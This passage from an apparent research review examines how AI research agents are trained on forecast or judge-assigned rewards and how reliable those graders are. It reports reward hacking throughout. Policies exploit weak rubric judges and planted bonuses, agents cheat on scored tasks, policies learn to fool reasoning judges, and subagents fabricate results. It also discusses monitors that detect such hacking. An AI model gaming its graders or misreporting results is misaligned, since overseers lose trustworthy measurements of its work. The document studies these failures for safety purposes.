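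The average autoregressive gain was 10.84 with random selection and 17.06 with top-rated selection. This difference is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the loss on one model, OLMo-3, is large enough to account for all of it. One randomly chosen experiment replaced part of OLMo-3's attention mechanism and happened to improve the model on that training task. The predictor then began to favour the change. By step 96, the change appeared in 53% of the proposals for OLMo-3 test situations, where it usually did harm.

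Running each experiment twice could have exposed a lucky result, but would have meant testing fewer proposals. Selecting the top-rated proposals avoided this error because the predictor had given the attention change a low rating, so nobody ran it. But selecting this way also leaves most forecasts that are too low uncorrected. A laboratory could guard against this by reserving a few runs for low-rated proposals.

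### Rescaling the forecasts

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) uses more real runs and corrects the forecasts differently. Its method, WMRL, trains agents on Kaggle-style tasks in which the agent writes a complete program. The predictor is a frozen copy of the agent's starting model, so the agent can't improve by learning from a stronger model.

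At each training step, WMRL runs every program in about 10% of the groups and compares the real scores with the forecasts. It then fits a curve that converts forecasts into likely real scores. The curve can flatten but never slope downwards. Suppose the predictor gives three programs scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, but past results suggest that such forecasts usually correspond to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The advantages then shrink:

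| Forecast | Advantage before rescaling | Rescaled score | Advantage after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.17 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| 0.6 | −0.07 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| 0.9 | +0.23 | 0.4 | +0.07 |

WMRL also gives the groups with real scores more weight in each update, depending on how wrong the rescaled forecasts have been:

**weight of a real group = 1 + current squared error / squared error after warm-up**

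A group with predicted scores has a weight of 1. Just after the warm-up, a real group has a weight of 2, so one real group alongside nine predicted groups supplies 2/11 (18%) of the total weight. If the squared error later doubles, the real group's weight rises to 3 and its share to 25%.

The table shows average leaderboard percentiles on two sets of unfamiliar tasks.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter agent | 9-billion-parameter agent | GPU-hours (4 and 9 billion) |
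|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 and 17.1 | 9.6 and 23.9 | None |
| Real scores only | 15.2 and 25.7 | 18.8 and 31.2 | 883 and 1,174 |
| Forecasts only | 12.9 and 23.1 | 16.1 and 28.0 | 269 and 330 |
| WMRL | 16.4 and 28.8 | 21.6 and 32.8 | 286 and 349 |

Forecasts alone produced much, but not all, of the improvement that real scores did. WMRL needed less than a third of the computing time of training on real scores, and its agents scored slightly higher. The higher scores are surprising, because replacing most of the real scores with noisier ones should make each update less accurate. The small lead may be due to chance, or the forecasts may have reduced the effect of luck in individual runs. The corrections seem to matter, since mixing the same real scores and forecasts without them gave lower averages than real scores alone.

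WMRL's curve can change the distance between two forecasts or make them equal, but it can't reverse their order. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues prove that the bias in the rewards shrinks towards zero, but their proof assumes that the predictor's systematic errors preserve the order of the true scores. The NanoChat change violates that assumption, because the predictor rated it above better proposals. LM2LM could correct the order because its predictor's input included which change had failed and on which model.

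In WMRL, however, if forecasts stop correlating with real scores, the fitted curve becomes flat and the predicted groups have no effect on training. The agent then learns only from the real runs, which is slow but avoids training on misleading rewards. This safeguard requires a larger share of real runs. WMRL runs about one in ten groups, while LM2LM's calibrations ran about one in 250 proposals.

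### Simulating only the slow steps

*DSWorld* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) runs some of a data-science agent's actions and simulates others within a single attempt. It trains a small network to estimate whether each action will take long to run. Quick actions, such as inspecting a table, run normally. For slow ones, such as training a model, a simulator predicts the output, including any error message and score. If an action takes longer than expected, the software stops it and uses the simulator instead.

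Unlike the predictors in LM2LM and WMRL, the simulator was trained specifically to predict the results of actions. It is based on Qwen3-8B and was trained on about 8,000 examples. Ten steps of reinforcement learning ran about 14 times faster with the simulator than with real execution.

Yang, Liu and Liu then tested the agents three times on each of 21 Kaggle tasks. The agent trained with real execution won seven medals in 63 attempts and the one trained with the simulator won six, so they did about equally well. The untrained agent won three. An agent trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulator won only one, which suggests that training with a poor simulator can be worse than no training, though the numbers are small.

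The simulator predicted whether code would run with 95% accuracy, but it chose the better of two programs only 51.8% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The agent therefore probably learned more from its rewards about writing working code than about choosing good methods. This helps a weak agent, whose programs often crash, but would help a stronger agent less. Ten steps may also be too few to show the drift that Lin and colleagues found, since their fixed predictor was still accurate at step 16.

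### What the proposer learns

LM2LM's proposer learned to take the model family into account. During training, the share of its OLMo-3 proposals that switched to a Muon-like optimiser rose from 7% to 78%, while the share for NanoChat fell to zero. In real runs, the switch improved 93% of the OLMo-3 proposals that included it, but made NanoChat worse. A proposer that had only memorised a list of good ideas would have suggested the switch for both.

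The 78% also shows that the proposals became less varied, despite the bonus for unusual approaches. Unlike in Si and colleagues' experiment, the best proposals improved too. The best of four autoregressive proposals gained 23.40 on average, compared with 11.39 before training. But Si and colleagues looked at the best of 128 or more, where variety matters much more. With that many attempts, the untrained proposer might find some of the same improvements by chance.

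Lin and colleagues say LM2LM improves research judgement. It covers one important part of that judgement, deciding what to try next when the goal is fixed. The researchers chose the goal, a lower loss, and limited proposals to a defined set of training settings, such as the learning-rate schedule, the network shape and the loss used in training. The proposer could combine these and suggest some new variants, but it couldn't change the data, the model size, the training budget or how the result was measured.

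The reward also discourages some good research habits. LM2LM penalises reruns, and it would usually give a low reward to a test that removes one part of a successful method to see why the method works. Because each reward depends only on the next experiment, the proposer isn't rewarded for suggesting an experiment that makes later ones more informative. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested individual proposals, not complete research projects.

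## How reliable the graders are and how training exploits them

Lin and colleagues could check their predictor's forecasts by running the experiments. Researchers can't check a judge's marks for a replication this way, so they compare them with experts' marks for the same work. Even good agreement may not last once researchers train a policy against the judge.

### JudgeEval and newer audits

Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a test for judges, alongside PaperBench. They took partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some made by altering the papers' original code, and graded every leaf of the rubrics by hand. Several language models then graded the same leaves.

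The usual summary of agreement is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed) and recall (the share of the experts' passes that the judge also passed):

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

| Judge | F1 | Cost of grading one submission |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | None |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
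| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

OpenAI used o3-mini for its main results because o1 cost over 12 times as much for almost the same score. o3-mini was 83% accurate, so it misgraded about one leaf in six.

It is hard to tell from F1 whether a judge errs more by passing bad work or by failing good work. Suppose experts pass 50 of 100 leaves. One judge passes 45 of those 50 and 15 that it should have failed, for an F1 of 0.82. A stricter judge passes 38 of the 50 and 4 that it should have failed, for an F1 of 0.83. A policy trained against the first judge would have almost four times as many false passes to learn from.

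F1 also doesn't show whether an error would affect training. If a judge wrongly passes the same leaf in every attempt in a group, all the scores rise equally and GRPO subtracts the increase along with the mean. Errors distort training only when they favour some attempts over others. JudgeEval can't measure these errors well, because people made its submissions and nobody had trained an agent against the judge. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is less accurate than an expert, and call for tests with submissions designed to fool it.

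A newer audit found almost the same level of agreement. In *RECLAIM*, Claude Sonnet 5 reads each agent's files and record of actions and gives a score from 0 to 10, which a fixed rule converts into a verdict on whether the agent reproduced the claim. Three people divided all 396 runs among themselves and graded them without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's verdicts matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82. These were real agents' attempts, and each verdict covered a whole run instead of one leaf. Because only one person graded each run, the audit can't show how often people would have disagreed.

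Agreement is lower for written reports. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested three judges on reports by AI research assistants such as OpenAI's Deep Research and found F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76 for pass-or-fail grades. With a third grade for partial success, the scores fell to 0.53–0.57. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad. But guessing would score about 0.5 with two evenly spread grades and 0.33 with three, so the judges beat chance by a similar margin in both cases.

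A judge may also find a fault but not lower the score enough for it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes publishing research in packages that AI agents can read and run, and uses a language model to audit them. When the researchers planted one kind of fault, the auditor labeled it critical in 22 of 23 cases but did not lower the score as far as the rubric required. In 17 of 23 packages, the auditor also rounded up its overall average just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. The paper recommends that language models only list faults and ordinary software calculate the grade. *RECLAIM* does something similar for serious faults. If the judge reports that an agent copied a number from the paper, the score is automatically zero.

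### What two judgements of the same replication have in common

Falck and colleagues compared their Replica judge with a simpler one that used the same coding model but had one set of general instructions for all tasks. They also collected 76 rankings from 19 experts, who ordered six attempts at a task from best to worst without knowing which agent had made each one. Four of the attempts came from different stages of Faraday's training, and Claude and Codex made one each.

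Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree:

**tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs**

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The last column below converts each tau into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, assuming no ties.

| Rankings compared | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, two separate gradings | 0.66 | 83% |
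| Simpler judge, two separate gradings | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and an expert | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and an expert | 0.15 | 58% |

The first row shows that the rubric judge is consistent, but not that it is accurate. A judge that always preferred the longest write-up would have a tau of 1 with itself. Grading the same work twice exposes random errors, but any preference built into the model or the rubric will appear both times.

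Consistency is still useful in training. Falck and colleagues had both judges score 128 rollouts eight times each and measured how much of the variation within each group was noise. Averaging three gradings by the rubric judge reduced the noise share as much as averaging eight by the simpler judge. But averaging can't remove a shared preference, and it gives the policy a clearer signal of that preference.

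The experts' disagreement doesn't fully explain the low figure of 0.19. Suppose each expert's ranking combines a view that all the experts share with independent personal noise. Under a Gaussian model, the tau of 0.30 between experts corresponds to a correlation of sin(π × 0.30 / 2), or 0.45. Each expert's correlation with the shared view is then √0.45, or 0.67, which converts back to a tau of 0.47. A judge that matched the shared view perfectly would therefore agree with an individual expert more often than two experts agree with each other. This is a rough calculation from ten tasks, but it suggests that a better judge could score well above 0.19.

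The choice of tasks probably lowered both human figures, which could be considerably higher on an average task. From 131 tasks that a general machine learning expert could assess, Falck and colleagues kept those where both judges saw large differences between the attempts, then picked the ten where the judges disagreed most about the order. When two judges put a pair in opposite orders, an expert has to contradict one of them. These attempts may also be unusually hard to compare, which would lower the agreement between experts.

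The same selection may have raised the judge's agreement with itself, because items with very different scores are less likely to change order when the judge grades them again. The gap between 0.66 and 0.19 therefore probably overstates how far the judge's consistency exceeds its accuracy.

The study's main purpose was to find out which judge the experts supported when the two judges disagreed. The experts sided with the rubric judge on 63% of disputed pairs, which was not significantly more than half (p = 0.109). Falck and colleagues describe their judge as having low noise and agreeing with human assessment, but their evidence for low noise is much stronger than their evidence for agreement.

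### Twenty-nine of forty-one

In the second Replica study, 11 experts ranked Faraday against Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), compared with about 14 expected by chance. They preferred it to Claude in 80% of the rankings and to Codex in 88%.

Falck and colleagues used only cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both rivals, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is good evidence that a large lead usually reflects a difference experts can see. Even so, in 12 of the 41 rankings an expert ranked a rival above Faraday.

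Because the study selected pairs in which the judge scored Faraday's attempt well ahead, it was more likely to include pairs in which the judge had overrated Faraday's attempt and underrated the other. It also excluded every pair in which the judge wrongly placed Faraday behind. The 71% is therefore neither the judge's accuracy nor Faraday's usual rate of success with experts.

Experts may agree more when they judge smaller pieces of work. For *PaperCritic* (2026), three experts rated 226 individual criticisms from reviews of seven conference papers. The agreement score was 0.597 between the experts and 0.624 between experts and a model. These scores aren't directly comparable with Replica's taus, but ranking also requires experts to decide how much each strength and weakness matters, which gives them more to disagree about.

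Another approach is to compare an agent's conclusion with the result of a real replication. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós et al., 2026) uses 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data. Twenty claims met the teams' preregistered criteria and 19 did not, so an agent that always endorsed the published claim would be right only about half the time. The benchmark tests whether an agent can judge if a published claim will hold up on new data, which most machine learning replication benchmarks do not test. However, each answer required a full human study, and a language model still has to grade some of the 3,128 intermediate steps.

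### When a policy trains against a weak judge

Reward hacking means raising a score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. The judge may mark criteria as met when they aren't, or the rubric may leave out something important, so that even a perfect judge would reward the wrong answers.

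GRPO trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on rubric grades of its answers to medical and scientific questions. One version was trained with grades from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with grades from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three outside models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers, but their grades were not used in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to pass. They measured how many of these all three outside judges rejected, weighted by importance:

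**exploitation rate = weight of new passes rejected by all three judges / weight of all new passes**

If an answer gains four equally weighted passes and the outside judges unanimously reject two, the rate is 50%.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

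Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed only 10.3% of all the medical criteria, according to the majority vote of the outside judges. That figure would have been a poor guide to how accurate the rewards were during training, because GPT-4o-mini was wrong to pass most of the criteria that the policy later learned to get passed.

On HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Its training reward kept rising, so the reward could not be used to decide when to stop training. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving on HealthBench when training ended.

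The false passes fell into three groups of similar size, which would be just as easy to find in a replication. Suppose a rubric for the invented optimiser paper requires the agent to tune both optimisers equally, run each five times, and compare their losses on unseen data. A judge might:

- pass an attempt that tuned both optimisers but ran each only once, because it met part of the criterion
- assume that the tuning was equal, although the agent never said so
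- accept losses on the training data, because they concern the right topic

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect general limits of rubric grading. But both judges are OpenAI models, so their shared developer could also explain the similarity.

### When the rubric leaves something out

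A more accurate judge didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three outside models compare the original model's medical answers with those it gave after training with the stronger judge. The outside models chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
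|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning, while only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

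The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the outside models with human experts on individual criteria, which doesn't establish that the models' overall preferences match the experts'. But PaperBench's rubrics have a similar imbalance, since all three types of leaf check that something is present and none penalises a false statement elsewhere in the submission. Replica's judge also scores integrity and the use of resources, so padding a replication should be less rewarding there.

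*Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a way to look for such omissions in research. Scientists help define rubrics for follow-up work on their own papers before they see what AI agents produce. They then read the agents' papers without knowing which agent wrote each one, and judge whether the work met the rubric's aims and whether it was good science. If a paper meets the aims but the scientist thinks it is poor science, the rubric is probably missing something.

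### Planting a flaw for the policy to find

Real judges have many preferences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one at a time. The policy's reward was:

**reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has the planted feature**

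The bonus rewarded four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific format. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on either general instructions or health questions and tested each feature separately. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and training data. The researchers put the start of the hacking at the point where the bonus was pulling the reward away from the ordinary score and the feature was common among highly rated answers.

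They also used an odds ratio to measure how strongly each feature was associated with good answers early in training. If a feature appears in a fifth of good answers (odds of 0.25) and a third of the others (odds of 0.5), its odds ratio is 0.5. The last column compares the policy's benchmark score with that of a policy trained without the bonus.

| Planted preference | Questions | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Score (without the bonus) |
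|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 (47.4) |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 (47.4) |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Specific format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 (47.4) |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 (33.3) |

Features that correlated with good answers tended to be found sooner, presumably because ordinary training was already making them more common. In research, one such feature would be a detailed account of controls, which careful researchers usually provide. A policy could learn to write one without running the controls.

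The features that training took longest to find did the most damage. Both policies that learned self-praise ended up worse than the untrained model, which had scored 42.8 on health and 31.7 on instructions. A 200-step trial run would have shown no sign of either decline.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a trick only if the policy tries it and the judge rewards it. The researchers looked for 14 families of tricks in 174,760 answers from an untrained policy and found only 19 examples. To test which tricks would spread, they added all 14 families to a short round of imitation training before reinforcement learning.

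Even a rate as low as 19 in 174,760 can matter in training, because 1,000 groups of 64 rollouts would contain about seven examples. If one of these were the only attempt in its group to pass, GRPO would reinforce it very strongly. Checking the judge's errors and the policy's habits before training should therefore help identify the most urgent flaws, though the habits will change once training starts.

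### The over-optimization law

Researchers had described the general pattern before rubric rewards became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured what happened to the large model's score, which they called the gold reward. For reinforcement learning, they found that this formula fitted well:

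**gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)**

Here d is how far the policy has moved from its starting point, measured as the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constant α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both constants depend on the smaller reward model.

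Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The gold reward is 1 when d is 1 and peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5. By the time d reaches 12.2, the whole gain has disappeared. The score the policy is trained to raise can keep increasing throughout.

In the weak-judge run by Mahmoud and colleagues, true quality also rose and then fell. But the formula describes reward models that imitate another model, so there is little reason to expect its constants to hold for a judge with a rubric. A trainer also can't calculate the peak in advance without some measure of true quality, which research lacks. Still, more training against an imperfect score can make a policy worse, as it also did when Lin and colleagues kept their outcome predictor's records fixed.

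### Cheating on scored tasks

Tasks with a measured score don't depend on a judge's opinion, but agents can cheat on them too. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes such tasks half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

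The high and low estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although they describe the same model. The estimate is higher if cheated tasks count as successes than if they count as failures. A trainer who uses task scores as rewards faces the same choice in every attempt, and rewarding a cheat also makes further cheating more likely.

### How much the defences help

Both PaperBench and Replica hide the rubric from the agent, which prevents it from copying the criteria into its report and makes the benchmark score more trustworthy. Hiding the rubric offers less protection in training, because every reward gives the policy some information about the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues did not give their policies the rubrics during training, and Wang, Hao and colleagues did not give theirs a description of the bonuses.

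PaperBench's clean rerun protects only against results that were typed in rather than computed. The *RECLAIM* judge goes further by tracing each reported number back to the program run that produced it. Neither check would catch a real but unfair experiment, such as one that compares a new optimiser with a barely tuned old one.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each wrongly pass 10% of unmet criteria. If their errors are independent, all three will pass the same unmet criterion only 0.1% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, the rate stays at 10%. Grading three times with the same model, as in Faraday's later training, mostly reduces noise. Judges from different developers would be a better defence, though requiring them all to agree would also fail more correct work.

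*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues against panels, at least for exams. With a rubric, small, inexpensive judges gave nearly the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation. But most of the benefit of those rubrics came from the official answer, and a scaled-down replication has no official answer. The choice of judge probably matters more on research rubrics. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on difficult, disputed rubric items in which 18 judges ranged from about 56% to 85% in balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

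Stronger judges may also fail in ways that are harder to notice. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies were trained against judges that reasoned before grading. The policies learned to produce answers that fooled the separate, supposedly more reliable judge used to check them. Grades from an outside panel are therefore useful evidence, but they can't replace occasional grading by people.

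A judge that can run code, like Replica's, has better evidence than one that only reads, which should make inventing results risky. But Replica's judge has only ten minutes, which is rarely enough to check everything, and a policy could learn which parts it tends to skip. The human study doesn't measure how much running code helps, because the two judges it compared differed only in their instructions.

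Trainers can also watch for hacking during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late outputs without seeing the planted bonus. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

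Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns the rubric's criteria during training. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the outside judges' scores peaked. The method can help a trainer decide when to stop, but it assumes the rubric is correct, so it can't reveal what is missing from the rubric.

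### Judging in hindsight

Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole rollout once it is finished may be harder to game than a verifiable reward. The writer of a test has to decide in advance what counts as success, which gives the policy a fixed target. A judge that sees what the agent did can penalise a trick nobody anticipated. In the LSTM task, for example, a judge could mark down an agent for steering the network towards the expected signal, even if no rule mentioned that method.

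This is an advantage over a simple test, but the grading still stays fixed during training. Replica's rubrics exist before training starts, and the judge's weights don't change as the policy learns, so any preference the judge has will still be there thousands of rollouts later. Policies exploited the judges in the experiments by Mahmoud and by Wang, Hao and their colleagues, even though those judges also graded finished answers. To keep the grading from staying fixed, someone would have to revise the rubric or the judge as new exploits appeared, much as Lin and colleagues added new experiments to their predictor's records.

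Falck and colleagues say it is not yet known whether training on open-ended tasks reduces reward hacking. They suggest that it might, citing rollouts where Faraday did the experiment properly and its rivals took shortcuts. But they chose those examples from the cases where Faraday's lead was largest, and its overall integrity scores only matched Claude's.

The first human study included attempts from four stages of Faraday's training. Repeating it on randomly chosen tasks would be a more direct test. If experts preferred the later attempts as strongly as the judge did, the rewards were probably teaching better replication. If the judge's scores kept rising after experts stopped seeing improvement, Faraday had begun learning to exploit the judge.

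## Comparison with open-ended research judged by experts

Recent scores on CORE-Bench show that agents can run existing research code well. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could also do research from scratch. They gave agents two open research questions and asked experts to review the results as conference papers, and the experts rejected both.

### Questions without a published answer

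The method, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, works as follows:

1. Researchers with an unpublished paper, already submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, write down its central question without hinting at promising approaches.
2. An agent works on the question for six days and writes its own paper.
3. The original researchers review the agent's paper on a conference review form.

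The agent can't look up the findings or remember them from training. The reviewers have spent months on the same question, so they can judge the answer in more detail than most conference reviewers could.

One question, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether changes to a language model's weights can adjust its personality traits separately and in combination. The other, from a team that includes researchers at the University of Toronto, concerned models that classify the rows of a table by reading labelled examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new, unlabelled data, but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to depend on something specific to this kind of model.

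Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for GPUs, and full web access. People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, to add a sixth day when the first drafts fell short, and to ask for clearer writing.

### The verdicts

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
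| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the paper on traits, objected that the agent had picked its five main traits by hand. The paper's main measure of a trait was also potentially circular. The agent trained a model on text typical of the trait, then counted how many typical words the model produced, so a model could score well by copying vocabulary. The agent's results also showed that changing weights worked no better than an existing method once the two had equal capacity.

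For the alarm, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, and none of them worked. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, confirmed from his own experience that these signals fail. But the agent then claimed that no internal signal could work, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". It went on to propose an alarm that could be used with any model and closely resembled earlier methods. This alarm scored 0.76 (0.5 is chance) on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

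The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines, and wrote literature reviews that impressed both reviewers. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more convincing. Subagents, which handled parts of the work, made up or misreported results five times, but the main agents caught every case.

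### Where the projects went wrong

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures:

- The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs. They dropped ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- They did not respond creatively to criticism. When AI reviewers found faults in the design, the agents mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims.
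- They never started over. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours and did not fundamentally change direction in the remaining days.
- They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline.
- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

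The table gives a rough estimate of whether each kind of proxy task would have exposed these failures.

| Failure | Replicating a paper | Predicting an outcome | Checkable subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | In part; a rubric can require a full comparison, but the paper shows what that involves | No | Rarely; the designer usually supplies the data |
| Uncreative response to criticism | Rarely; the paper supplies a working method | No | In part; caveats don't improve a measured score |
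| Failure to start over | Only for a faulty implementation | In part; forecasts could show that the next experiment is unpromising | In part; a flat score shows that the agent is stuck |
| Unused time and money | Yes | No | Yes, if the task is long enough |
| Forgotten instructions | Rarely; most attempts last hours, not days | No | Rarely, for the same reason |

Benchmarks had already shown the poor use of time. Most models in the original PaperBench tests stopped early. According to the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a benchmark on improving small language models, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped. The weak evidence, which counted most against both papers, is much harder to detect with a proxy task because the task designer has usually chosen suitable data already.

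### AI reviewers as a source of rewards

The agents could send drafts to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. The subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the experts, including that the traits were hand-picked. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, a reliable AI reviewer could supply rewards for open-ended research directly, without a proxy task.

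Two bad papers can't show whether the reviewer is reliable, as the researchers acknowledge, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. Such a reviewer would also be useless for training, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of equal scores. A proper test would include both papers that experts admire and papers they reject.

The AI reviews also gave too little weight to the most serious problems. For example, they listed the choice of data beside many minor faults, while the experts treated it as a central one. An agent trained on such reviews might learn to fix the minor faults first. The external reviewing tools also disagreed. One of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

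### How much two cases can show

Before seeing any results, 12 of the study's coauthors predicted how the agents would do. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%. Ten of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Most also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors and to report results selectively, but Kirgis and colleagues found neither.

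The verdicts say little about whether 30% was a good estimate. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each question, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of two failures is:

**(1 − p)² = (1 − 0.3)² = 49%**

Even if agents succeeded 77% of the time, two attempts would both fail about one time in 20. The study is better evidence about how agents fail than about how often they fail, because the same problems appeared in two pilot runs and in a further run on the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That further run was improved by using a real dataset with a natural change in it. But the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and left little for testing its best one properly.

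The reviewers weren't blind, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. They also coauthored the evaluation, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The researchers disclose these possible biases and have published the reviews. Specific objections, such as the one to the unsupported generalization from a few failed signals to all possible signals, can be judged on their merits regardless of who raised them.

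Kirgis and colleagues also set a high standard by comparing six days of an agent's work with papers that had taken people months, so the study doesn't show whether a person could have done better in six days. It also doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The team could not test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

Some AI-written papers have passed blind review. AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, submitted three manuscripts to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a major language-processing conference, though people helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues object that developers can submit many papers and mention only the successes. This objection is weaker for AI Scientist-v2 because its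 two unsuccessful submissions are publicly known. Still, one workshop paper is weak evidence of research ability.

### Scores before and after an idea is tried

Expert review of finished research is slow, so it is tempting to have reviewers grade the plan instead. But in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, reviewers' scores for a language model's ideas fell further than those for experts' ideas once 43 researchers had carried them out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the steps of this and other projects, gives the average changes in score:

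| Measure | Model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

When judged as proposals, the model's ideas scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the experts' ideas scored 4.83. Afterwards, the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' ideas 4.78. The model's lead disappeared, but the final difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that the experts' ideas were better.

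One reason for the fall is that reviewers of a proposal often have to speculate about results, while reviewers of a finished project can see them. The way the model's ideas were chosen may also have contributed. The system started from 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament. Choosing the ideas that look best before they are tested tends to favour overrated ones, as it did when LM2LM trained its proposer on forecasts.

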